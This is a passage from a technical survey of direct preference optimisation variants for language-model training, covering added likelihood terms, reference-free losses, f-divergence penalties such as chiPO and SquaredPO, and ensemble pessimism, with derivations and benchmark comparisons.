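Pang and colleagues caution that the model wrote almost all of its own training solutions, so both responses in a pair were reasonably likely from the start. They leave open whether the likelihood term is necessary for responses from other models, and how it performs on tasks without a clear best answer. The developers of Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B also added a likelihood term to their preference training in 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches combining the two losses for reasoning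 and gives a setting for Hugging Face's training library that weights them equally.

For a chosen response of 200 tokens, the likelihood term with α = 1 puts a constant weight of 1/200 = 0.005 on the gradient of the response's log-probability. DPO's own weight starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1 and falls below 0.005 once the margin passes about 29, after which the likelihood term has the larger weight.

In the earlier example of two overlapping gradients, DPO lowers the chosen log-probability by 0.6 for each unit of its weight, while the likelihood term raises it by 1 for each unit of its own weight. The chosen response would therefore lose probability until the margin reached about 24, then start to regain it.

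### Reading the term as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the likelihood term from a game between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward function r. As in the pessimistic objective of Fisch and colleagues, the policy maximises the lowest value that any r gives to

η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_BT(r).

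Here E_base is an average over responses from a baseline policy, L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss on the stored comparisons, and η is a weight. The adversary chooses rewards to make the policy look worse than the baseline, but rewards that contradict the comparisons raise L_BT. The policy gains little by moving to responses that nobody judged, because the adversary can give them low rewards without raising L_BT.

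The derivation first swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which again requires a suitable set of reward functions. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the RLHF optimum π_r, and the maximum of E_π[r] − β · KL is β · log Z. Writing r in terms of π_r, as in the derivation of DPO, makes the log Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, the loss that remains is

L = L_DPO + ηβ · E_base[ −log π(y|x) ].

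If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the second term is the likelihood term without division by length. Liu and colleagues call the method RPO, for regularised preference optimisation. They note that β in DPO changes only the size of each pair's gradient, while the new term also changes its direction.

The theory permits other baselines. If the baseline is the reference policy, the added term equals ηβ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. Fisch and colleagues use this KL term in pessimistic DPO. It opposes a greedy policy, whereas the likelihood term favours one when each prompt has a single chosen response, because the term is lowest when that response has probability 1.

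Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with three responses and a single comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss allows a policy that gives half its probability to the unjudged response c, whereas RPO's policy gives all its probability to a. RPO's policy is correct here because they make c the worst response, but RPO would have learned the same policy from this comparison if c had been the best.

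They also prove that with N comparisons, the policy's expected true reward falls short of any chosen target policy's by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N. The data need to cover only the target policy, a much weaker condition than the global coverage DPO requires. However, the bound contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 14 when R is 1 but nearly 500 million when R is 10. The guarantee also covers only expected reward, so a policy that always gives the same excellent response satisfies it.

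Liu and colleagues retrained two Zephyr chat models of about 7 billion parameters with η = 0.005. By their formula, the likelihood term then adds only 1% to the DPO gradient that raises the chosen response's likelihood at the start of training, whatever β is. The chosen responses still ended up notably more likely than under DPO.

| | DPO, Mistral-based | RPO, Mistral-based | DPO, Gemma-based | RPO, Gemma-based |
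|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts per model, differences of that size could arise by chance. The rise in the likelihood of chosen responses is not itself evidence of better text. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a rise can make the text worse.

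### A penalty that switches off

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues propose DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference:

L = −log σ( β · [ ρ − λ · max(0, −a(y_w)) ] ),

where a(y_w) is again the log-ratio of policy to reference and λ is a weight. Each nat that the chosen response loses relative to the reference cancels λ nats of margin. Once the response is back at its reference probability, the loss is identical to DPO's.

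The three policies used earlier to illustrate DPO's many optima also show the difference from a likelihood term. The reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3, and all three policies have the same margin and DPO loss.

| Policy | Chosen | Unseen | Likelihood term, −log π(y_w) | DPO-Positive, max(0, −a(y_w)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0 |
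| C | 10⁻⁶ | almost 1 | 13.8 | 12.6 |

Both terms heavily penalise policy C, which gives the chosen response almost no probability. But the likelihood term also penalises the broader policy B more than the greedy policy A, while the DPO-Positive term penalises A and B equally.

If every response has its own logit, training on this pair never lowers the probability of the chosen response, A, so DPO-Positive behaves exactly like DPO. A's logit keeps rising, and the policy approaches always producing A.

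The choice of term matters more when the underlying loss has a finite target. In the earlier three-response example at β = 0.5, IPO training ended with probabilities of 0.46 for the chosen response, 0.17 for the rejected one and 0.37 for the unseen one. A one-sided penalty like DPO-Positive's would leave this result unchanged. Adding a likelihood term, even with a tiny weight, would eventually move the policy to about 0.73, 0.27 and 0, so the rejected response would gain some of the probability that the unseen one lost.

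This pull towards a single answer is weaker when a prompt has several chosen responses, as in the GSM8K experiment. The likelihood term then favours probabilities that match how often each one occurs in the data. Many datasets, however, contain only one chosen response per prompt.

Both terms are more useful when responses share parameters. In the earlier example with a single trainable weight, teaching a policy to prefer "No" to "Never" eventually made it always answer "Yes". At β = 0.1, the optimal policies with the added terms are as follows.

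| Loss | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, for comparison | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO with likelihood term, weight 0.005 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| DPO with likelihood term, weight 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

With a large enough coefficient, either term gives the loss a finite optimum and prevents the greedy policy, because the model's single weight can no longer widen the margin without making "No" less likely. DPO-Positive keeps "No" at exactly its reference probability for any λ above about 9, regardless of β. When λ is below 0.5, it has no lasting effect and the policy still collapses onto "Yes".

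*Smaug* reports that DPO lowers the probability of chosen responses, especially when the two responses differ by only a few edits. DPO-Positive beat DPO on a wide range of datasets and tasks, including datasets whose pairs differ more, and on MT-Bench with everything else held equal. In early 2024, Smaug-72B, trained with DPO-Positive, became the first open model to average above 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. This result is weaker evidence for the loss than the controlled comparisons, because it also depends on the starting model and the data.

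### Pushing less on close calls

Another way to protect the chosen response is to weaken the downward push on the rejected one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, do this according to how close the two responses are in quality. A reward model scores both responses on a scale of length 1, and the difference d in their scores multiplies the rejected log-ratio:

L = −log σ( β · [ a(y_w) − d · a(y_l) ] ).

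At d = 1 this is DPO. The bracket equals d · ρ + (1 − d) · a(y_w), so lowering d moves weight from the margin to the likelihood of the chosen response. For a near-tie, almost all the weight is on that likelihood.

Lan and colleagues illustrate the method with two correct solutions to a simple arithmetic problem, which the reward model scores 0.95 and 0.91.

| Model | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Difference |
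|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

MaPPO kept the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly reduced the gap between two almost equally good responses. With d = 0.04, the loss on this pair pushes the rejected response down only 4% as hard as it pushes the chosen one up, so most of the rejected response's 278-nat fall in log-probability probably comes from training on other pairs.

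Adding the same factor to IPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate from 53.0% to 64.4% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical questions, but only from 27.8% to 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Adding it to DPO raised the win rate from 45.5% to 59.2% on Arena-Hard and from 32.0% to 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2. MaPPO uses the size of the reward gap as well as which response won, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information. Lan and colleagues note that Nemotron-4 340B had already been trained with a constraint based on reward margins.

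### Losses without a reference

Some methods drop the reference policy altogether. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation, 2024) and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation, 2024) keep a likelihood term instead. CPO's loss is

L = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x).

The first part is DPO with a reference that gives every response the same probability. With such a reference, the KL penalty in the full RLHF objective would favour variety but would not distinguish fluent text from random tokens.

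ORPO works with p̄(y), the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and compares odds:

L = −log p̄(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[ p̄(y_w)/(1 − p̄(y_w)) ] − log[ p̄(y_l)/(1 − p̄(y_l)) ] ).

For a prompt with one chosen response, both losses are lowest when that response has probability 1, so the optimal policy is greedy. The likelihood terms keep the policy close to the chosen responses, but neither loss keeps it close to the model it started from.

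SimPO (simple preference optimisation, 2024) has neither a reference nor a likelihood term. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, write its loss as

L = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β · log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ ),

where γ is a target reward margin. Unlike IPO's target, γ does not stop training. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the two sides of the comparison balance when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher per token than the rejected one's. The gradient still has half its maximum weight there, and it continues to widen the gap. At a gap of 2 per token, which is 200 nats in total for two responses of 100 tokens each, the weight is 5% of the maximum.

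Dividing log-probability by length keeps SimPO from favouring a response merely because it has fewer tokens, but it does not protect the chosen response. If the average log-probability per token of both responses falls by 0.5, the loss stays the same, while a chosen response of 100 tokens becomes e⁵⁰ times less likely. The policy is restrained because the loss flattens as the gap between the two responses widens, and because training uses a low learning rate and a short run. Jang and colleagues found SimPO's results highly sensitive to γ. Papers also differ on whether β multiplies γ, so the same value of γ can give target margins that differ several-fold.

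The early papers on these methods reported improvements over DPO, but later comparisons are less favourable to ORPO and CPO. Jang and colleagues tuned each method and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama columns use different preference datasets.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct, first dataset | Llama 3 8B Instruct, second dataset | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
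|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 19.8 |
| ORPO | 27.0 | 35.7 | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| CPO | 28.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 25.1 |
| SimPO | 43.5 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 32.8 |

SimPO always beat DPO here, but ORPO and CPO never did. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, found the same order for CPO, DPO and SimPO in all four of their settings. The order differed when Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SimPO scored lower than DPO and CPO on AlpacaEval 2 (25.2%, against 32.0% and 32.9%) but much higher on Arena-Hard (64.2%, against 45.5% and 47.6%).

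These comparisons all come from papers promoting their own methods, and none of the scores measures how concentrated the policies became. ORPO's and CPO's low scores do not show that a likelihood term harms chat models, because both methods also remove the reference model.

### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly

If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, DPO's gradient can fade while the policy still favours that response. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1 and the log-odds for the chosen response are −3 under the reference and −1 under the policy. The margin is 2, so the gradient's weight has already fallen to 0.12, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

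A better reference helps only partly. Even a model that SimPO had already trained ranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback wrongly. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose Hybrid-DPO, which treats the reference as neutral on such pairs:

L = −log σ( β · [ δ − max(0, δ_ref) ] ),

where δ and δ_ref are the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one under the policy and the reference. In the example, the gradient's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73. They abbreviate the method HyPO, but it has no connection with the HyPO of Song and colleagues.

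This correction weakens regularisation where the reference differs most from the labels. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a response that has log-odds of −20 under the reference, and β = 0.1. DPO's optimal margin is 13.9, which leaves the rejected response about 460 times as likely as the chosen one. Hybrid-DPO's optimal margin is 33.9, which makes the chosen response about a million times as likely as the rejected one. If annotators are unanimous, the optimal margin is infinite, as it is for DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the reference is right, their loss may amplify the error.

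With the same data, starting model and settings, Hybrid-DPO beat DPO in 55.9% of comparisons. It raised the share of evaluation pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and raises the required log-odds by 10 nats on every pair. In the Llama 3 tests, this full version averaged 8.9 points more than DPO, and the clipping alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

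Jang and colleagues replace the reference instead of correcting it. Their method, IRPO (unrelated to the iterative method of Pang and colleagues), regularises the policy towards π_w, the unknown distribution that produced the chosen responses. It also subtracts β · log π_l from the reward, where π_l is the distribution that produced the rejected ones. The resulting optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ] · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

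A classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected responses estimates the ratio between a response's probabilities under the chosen and rejected distributions. This gives each pair its own target in place of SimPO's fixed γ. However, the ratio is poorly suited to keeping text fluent. Nonsense can have a ratio near 1 if it is equally unlikely under both distributions, whereas an ordinary reference policy would give it almost no probability.

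With length normalisation, IRPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected measure in all four settings, but beat SimPO in only one. Its main practical advantage over SimPO is that it has one fewer hyperparameter to tune.

### Penalising the reference's own answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third response to each pair: the one the reference produces by greedy decoding. DPO with Penalization, which shares the abbreviation DPOP with DPO-Positive, lowers the probability of this response while the policy still considers the rejected response likelier than the chosen one. The loss is

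L = L_DPO + λ · max(0, −δ) · L_pen,

where δ is again the policy's log-odds for the chosen response, treated as a constant in the gradient. In the best version, L_pen falls as the average log-probability of the greedy response falls, and its gradient fades once the policy finds that response unlikely.

Early in training, this response is often among the policy's most likely outputs. Lowering the probability of a likely output spreads probability out, so the penalty could counteract the squeezing effect. But the penalty gets stronger as the ranking error grows, and it can become stronger than the preference loss. If the rejected response leads by 50 nats and the greedy response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, Sun's best Llama setting pushes it down with a weight of 0.17, more than three times DPO's initial weight at β = 0.1.

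The following scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. AlphaDPO is a variant that sets each pair's target from the policy and the reference.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8 | 66.9 |
| SimPO | 44.0 | 73.1 |
| AlphaDPO | 41.5 | 74.9 |
| DPO with Penalization | 46.4 | 78.2 |

The type of penalty matters. On Llama 3, a penalty measured relative to the reference scored 43.9, while one that lowered each token's probability directly scored 41.4, slightly below plain DPO. Sun ranked the settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the best scores are probably somewhat inflated. The fifth-best setting for Llama 3 scored 43.5, below SimPO.

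Sun reports no measure of how varied the outputs were, so the effect on squeezing is untested. The penalty also applies whether or not the reference's answer is good. If the annotated pair contains two poor responses and the reference would have answered well, the policy learns to avoid the better answer. Sun leaves to future work the question of when to penalise the reference's answer.

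## Replacing the KL penalty

The logarithm in DPO's implicit reward comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. If developers measure distance from the reference policy in another way, another function takes the logarithm's place in the loss. That function acts on the probability ratio

t(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

which is 1 for a response whose probability has not changed since training began. Write t_w and t_l for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO and IPO depend only on t_w/t_l, so they cannot tell a pair that has risen from one that has fallen. With most other functions, the loss depends on the size of each ratio as well.

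### From a divergence to a loss

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive the general version, f-DPO. They measure the distance between policy and reference with an f-divergence,

D_f = E[ f( t(y) ) ], with y drawn from π_ref,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the usual KL penalty, also known as reverse KL. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the term that Fisch and colleagues add in pessimistic DPO. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average, also belongs to the family.

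The policy now has to maximise E[r] − β · D_f. Suppose the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. Shifting a little probability from one response to another then cannot improve the objective, so r(x, y) − β · f′(t(y)) must have the same value for every response, where f′ is the derivative of f. The reward is therefore β · f′(t(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as β · log Z(x) did for DPO, and leaves

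L = −log σ( β · [ f′(t_w) − f′(t_l) ] ).

For reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, and the loss is DPO's.

The derivation fails if the optimal policy gives a response zero probability, because that probability no longer determines the response's reward. An f whose slope goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero prevents this, since removing the last bit of probability from a response would always raise the penalty by more than it raises the expected reward. Both KL divergences and Jensen-Shannon meet this condition. The chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)², does not, because its slope at zero is only −2.

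### Accuracy and variety

Wang and colleagues expected other divergences to produce more varied text, because reverse KL penalises a policy only lightly for dropping many of the reference's answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much these responses overlap, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

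| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The α-divergences lie between reverse and forward KL. Variety rises as accuracy falls. Forward KL's accuracy of 54% is close to guessing, so its policy may be more varied mainly because it learned less from the comparisons. Separating this from the effect of the divergence itself would require a comparison with DPO at a larger β, chosen to give the same accuracy. Jensen-Shannon loses almost no accuracy but gains very little variety.

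In a film-review task with GPT-2-large, entropy was again lowest under reverse KL and highest under forward KL. f-DPO reached higher rewards than PPO at a given divergence. Wang and colleagues found that calibration errors grew during training under the divergences they tested and that a larger β slowed this growth.

### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, want a stronger penalty for a different reason. They argue that KL is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its estimated rewards. The cost of favouring a response grows only with the logarithm of t, while the data say less and less about a response as it becomes rarer under the reference. The chi-squared divergence grows with t itself. To get round its finite slope at zero, they add the two penalties together:

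f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t, so f′(t) = t + log t.

The chi-squared part restrains increases and the KL part makes the derivation valid. The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO by the extra t and by a clip:

L = −log σ( clip( β · [ t_w + log t_w − t_l − log t_l ] ) ).

The clip keeps the bracketed quantity, multiplied by β, between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true rewards.

A short calculation shows how strongly the underlying objective limits any one response. The average of t over the reference's responses is exactly 1, so at least one response has t ≤ 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so the most favoured response must satisfy

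t + log t ≤ 1 + R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, t cannot exceed 8.8, whereas the limit under the KL penalty is e¹⁰, about 22,000. A 50-token answer with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ would stay below 10⁻¹⁹ at the χPO optimum, however good it was. One response can still have nearly all the probability, but only if its reference probability was already more than about 11%.

### A guarantee that needs one covered policy

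Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs data covering everything the policy might produce. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs much less. For any policy π, they define the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

The reference has C = 1. A policy that keeps only the best tenth of the reference's output, in the same proportions, has C = 10. With n preference comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by an amount that shrinks as √(C/n), where C is computed for that comparison policy alone. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could select.

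The proof assumes that the reference generated the stored responses, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. It also restricts training to policies whose implicit rewards, now β · (t + log t), lie within a fixed range. The bound includes a factor of e^(2R), so, like the bound of Liu and colleagues, it is useful only when the rewards span a narrow range. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know. If they choose β without knowing C, the shortfall grows with C instead of √C.

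For text, the coefficient also limits which policies the trained policy can be expected to match. It is enormous for a policy that always gives the same long answer, so the useful comparisons are with policies that spread probability over a fairly wide range of answers.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives half of its probability to a safe response with a reward of ½. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but it isn't known in advance which is which. The fourth response has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability. With n = 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and training may then pick the wrong one. The exact optima at β = 0.1 are as follows.

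| Policy | Safe response | Favoured rare response | Reward if the guess is wrong | Reward if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| χPO | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

DPO favours a response that appears in no comparison. If that response is poor, DPO's policy earns less reward than the reference. DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response, the best one in the data, which is another way likelihood displacement can arise. χPO is nearly certain to earn a reward close to ½, but it forgoes most of the possible gain. A larger β would make DPO more cautious, but Huang and colleagues extend the example to show that no β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee. They also prove that adding a likelihood term, as Liu and colleagues do, fails on the same problem. The guarantee for that method requires a convex set of policies,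 which neural networks don't provide.

No method can provide the guarantee without the Bradley-Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of general preferences that no algorithm can distinguish using the data, even though the data cover an optimal policy well. Every algorithm therefore falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it receives.

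### Testing χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on the Reddit summarisation data and used GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are against a common baseline and are averages over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
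| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, χPO does not beat DPO by more than the margin of error. However, a poor choice of β or too long a training run harms χPO far less than DPO. χPO also kept a much lower KL divergence from the reference model at the same β.

Part of this robustness comes from the scale of β. At β = 0.005, an 80% preference corresponds to a DPO margin of 277 nats, which leaves DPO almost unregularised. At the same β, a modest rise in the chosen response's log-probability satisfies the χPO loss. Comparing the two methods at matched KL divergence would show more clearly whether the shape of the penalty itself matters.

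### SquaredPO

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show that f need not be convex. If the slope f′(t) has a limit at zero, the derivation of the f-DPO loss works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. They call such functions DPO-inducing.

They add another condition to deal with likelihood displacement, and the argument for it begins with a different objective. Suppose the penalty covers only the stored responses to a prompt and ignores all others:

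maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · Σ π_ref(y|x) · f( t(y) ), summed over stored responses only.

This objective is poor because the policy can move to unseen responses without penalty. But the same steps as before turn it into the same f-DPO loss, so minimising that loss is as consistent with this objective as with the one developers intended.

Let c be the value of t at which f is lowest, and suppose some unseen response has at least as high a reward as any stored one. If a stored response has t above c, moving some of its probability to that unseen response lowers the penalty without reducing the reward. At the optimum, every stored response therefore has t ≤ c, including the chosen one. For the KL penalty, c is 1/e ≈ 0.37, so even the best stored response loses almost two thirds of its probability. For χPO, c is 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call f displacement-resistant if c is at least 1.

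They choose f(t) = ½(log t)², whose minimum is at t = 1. The derivative is (log t)/t, and the loss, SquaredPO, is

L = −log σ( β · [ (log t_w)/t_w − (log t_l)/t_l ] ).

This resembles DPO with β replaced by β/t, which is separate for each response. When the chosen response becomes less likely, its β/t grows, and Pipano and colleagues suggest that this stronger regularisation counteracts the fall.

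The condition c ≥ 1 removes one reason for displacement but does not prevent it. If the best unseen response has a reward 1 higher than a stored response's and β = 0.1, the restricted objective still cuts the stored response to 17% of its reference probability under SquaredPO, compared with 0.002% under KL. Pipano and colleagues state that they have proved the condition necessary but not sufficient.

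The location of f's minimum is also not determined by the loss. The average of t − 1 under the reference is always zero, so adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves the minimum without changing the divergence or the f-DPO loss. For example, f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the ordinary KL penalty and the ordinary DPO loss, but its minimum is at t = 1, so DPO meets both conditions in this form. Any practical advantage of SquaredPO must therefore come from the shape of (log t)/t, not from where f has its minimum.

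### SquaredPO in training

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs on the Reddit summaries at β = 0.01. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 512 validation posts with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
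| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that longer training did to DPO, but none of the methods clearly improved on the starting model, so the experiment shows little successful learning. After one epoch, the three methods scored about the same on general chat tests, with length-corrected win rates of 29.2% to 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Among the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. In a smaller test with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%, respectively.

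The per-response β does not fully explain this. The gradient of the loss pushes each response's log-probability with a strength proportional to (1 − log t)/t. If the chosen response has fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one by 3, this factor is 5.4 for the chosen response and 80 for the rejected one. The downward push therefore grows faster than the upward one, which should make displacement worse at each step in a network with shared parameters. The loss can even decrease when both responses become less likely. With the margin fixed at 1 and β = 0.01, the loss is 0.68 for log-ratios of 0 and −1 but almost zero for log-ratios of −5 and −6.

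A more likely reason for the small falls is that SquaredPO stops early. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a margin of 500 nats to bring a pair's loss down to 0.007, whereas SquaredPO needs the rejected response's log-probability to fall by only 4.7 nats. DPO with a much larger β might keep the falls as small. Stopping early doesn't fully explain them, though, because 89% of the chosen responses whose log-probability fell in the first epoch under SquaredPO did not fall further in the second.

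Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they tested win rates on one model and one dataset, with LoRA throughout. They used a standard β for DPO and did not tune it for SquaredPO, which may have hurt SquaredPO's performance in the first epoch.

### What the new penalties do about greedy policies

f-DPO requires f′ to go to minus infinity at zero, and this condition leaves DPO's main weakness in place. A policy can bring an unclipped loss on a unanimous pair arbitrarily close to zero by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero. This holds for every f-DPO loss and every β, and none of these losses has a finite target like IPO's.

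Replacing the KL penalty changes how far the log-probabilities of the two responses must shift before the pair has little further effect on training. The next table shows, for β = 0.1, how many nats one response's log-probability must change to reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.007 if the other's stays fixed.

| Loss | f′(t) | Fall in the rejected response | Rise in the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
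| DPO | log t + 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log( 2t/(1 + t) ) | 51 | impossible |
| Forward KL | −1/t | 3.9 | impossible |
| χPO without clipping | t + log t | 49 | 3.9 |
| SquaredPO | (log t)/t | 2.9 | impossible |

χPO restrains increases. Once a chosen response is about 50 times as likely as under the reference, its pair has almost no further influence. For falling responses χPO is hardly different from DPO, since t + log t is nearly log t when t is small. Forward KL and SquaredPO restrain decreases, and the gradient all but vanishes if the rejected response falls by one more nat. In a run of ordinary length, all three should therefore stay much further from a greedy policy than DPO at the same β.

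SquaredPO also stops rewarding increases in the chosen response's probability once t, its ratio to the reference probability, reaches e ≈ 2.7, where (log t)/t peaks at 0.37. Beyond that point, raising the probability increases the loss, so a gradient step lowers the probability again. This cap matters most for text, where a response usually starts with a tiny probability. If the reference already gives a response a probability above 37%, t can never reach e and the cap has no effect.

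When annotators disagree, the optimum is finite and the penalties differ more. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and 80% of annotators prefer the first, then at β = 0.1 the optimal probability of the second is about one in a million under DPO, seven in a million under χPO, 3.5% under forward KL and 7.2% under SquaredPO. χPO has so little effect here because its penalty is strong only for large increases in probability, and neither response can more than double its probability. If all annotators agree, the optimal probability of the response they reject is zero under all four losses.

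χPO's clip changes this last result. With R = 1, the loss is constant once the clipped quantity reaches 2, so the pair stops affecting training there. As with the hinge loss, a greedy policy then has the same loss as a moderate one. The clip also removes the gradient at the other end, so a pair that the policy orders very wrongly gets no correction.

These losses also do not determine where the remaining probability goes. The earlier policies A, B and C all have the same DPO loss. Without the clip, their χPO link differences are 35.6, 33.7 and 32.2, which is only a slight preference for A, which almost always gives the chosen response, over C, which almost always gives the unseen one. With the clip at R = 1 and β = 0.1, all three have the same χPO loss. The limit of 8.8 on t comes from an objective that covers every response, but a loss on stored pairs enforces it only for responses in the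 data.

### Pessimism when another model wrote the data

χPO's guarantee requires the reference to have written the stored responses, but many datasets contain text from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace the stronger penalty with an ensemble. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains a LoRA policy on each. The loss is DPO's with a positive shift λ inside the sigmoid, −log σ(βρ + λ), so that each policy infers a smaller reward gap from the same preference.

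The policies come together when the model generates text. Apart from a factor that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale, a response's score is the lowest probability that any member gives it:

π_out(y|x) ∝ min over k of π_k(y|x).

Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another gives them (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The minimum is 0.05 for each response, so the combined policy gives each one third. If both members had favoured the first response, it would have kept its 90%. PEPO therefore removes a greedy preference that only some members share, but not one that they all learned. The shift λ, which Barla and colleagues treat as a fixed setting in practice, doesn't give the loss a finite minimum on a unanimous pair.

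PEPO can use rejection sampling to avoid summing the minimum over all possible texts, which is infeasible. A member proposes a response, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the combined score divided by the proposer's own probability. In the example of disagreement, it would accept only 15% of proposals. Barla and colleagues mostly use a faster approximation that combines the members token by token.

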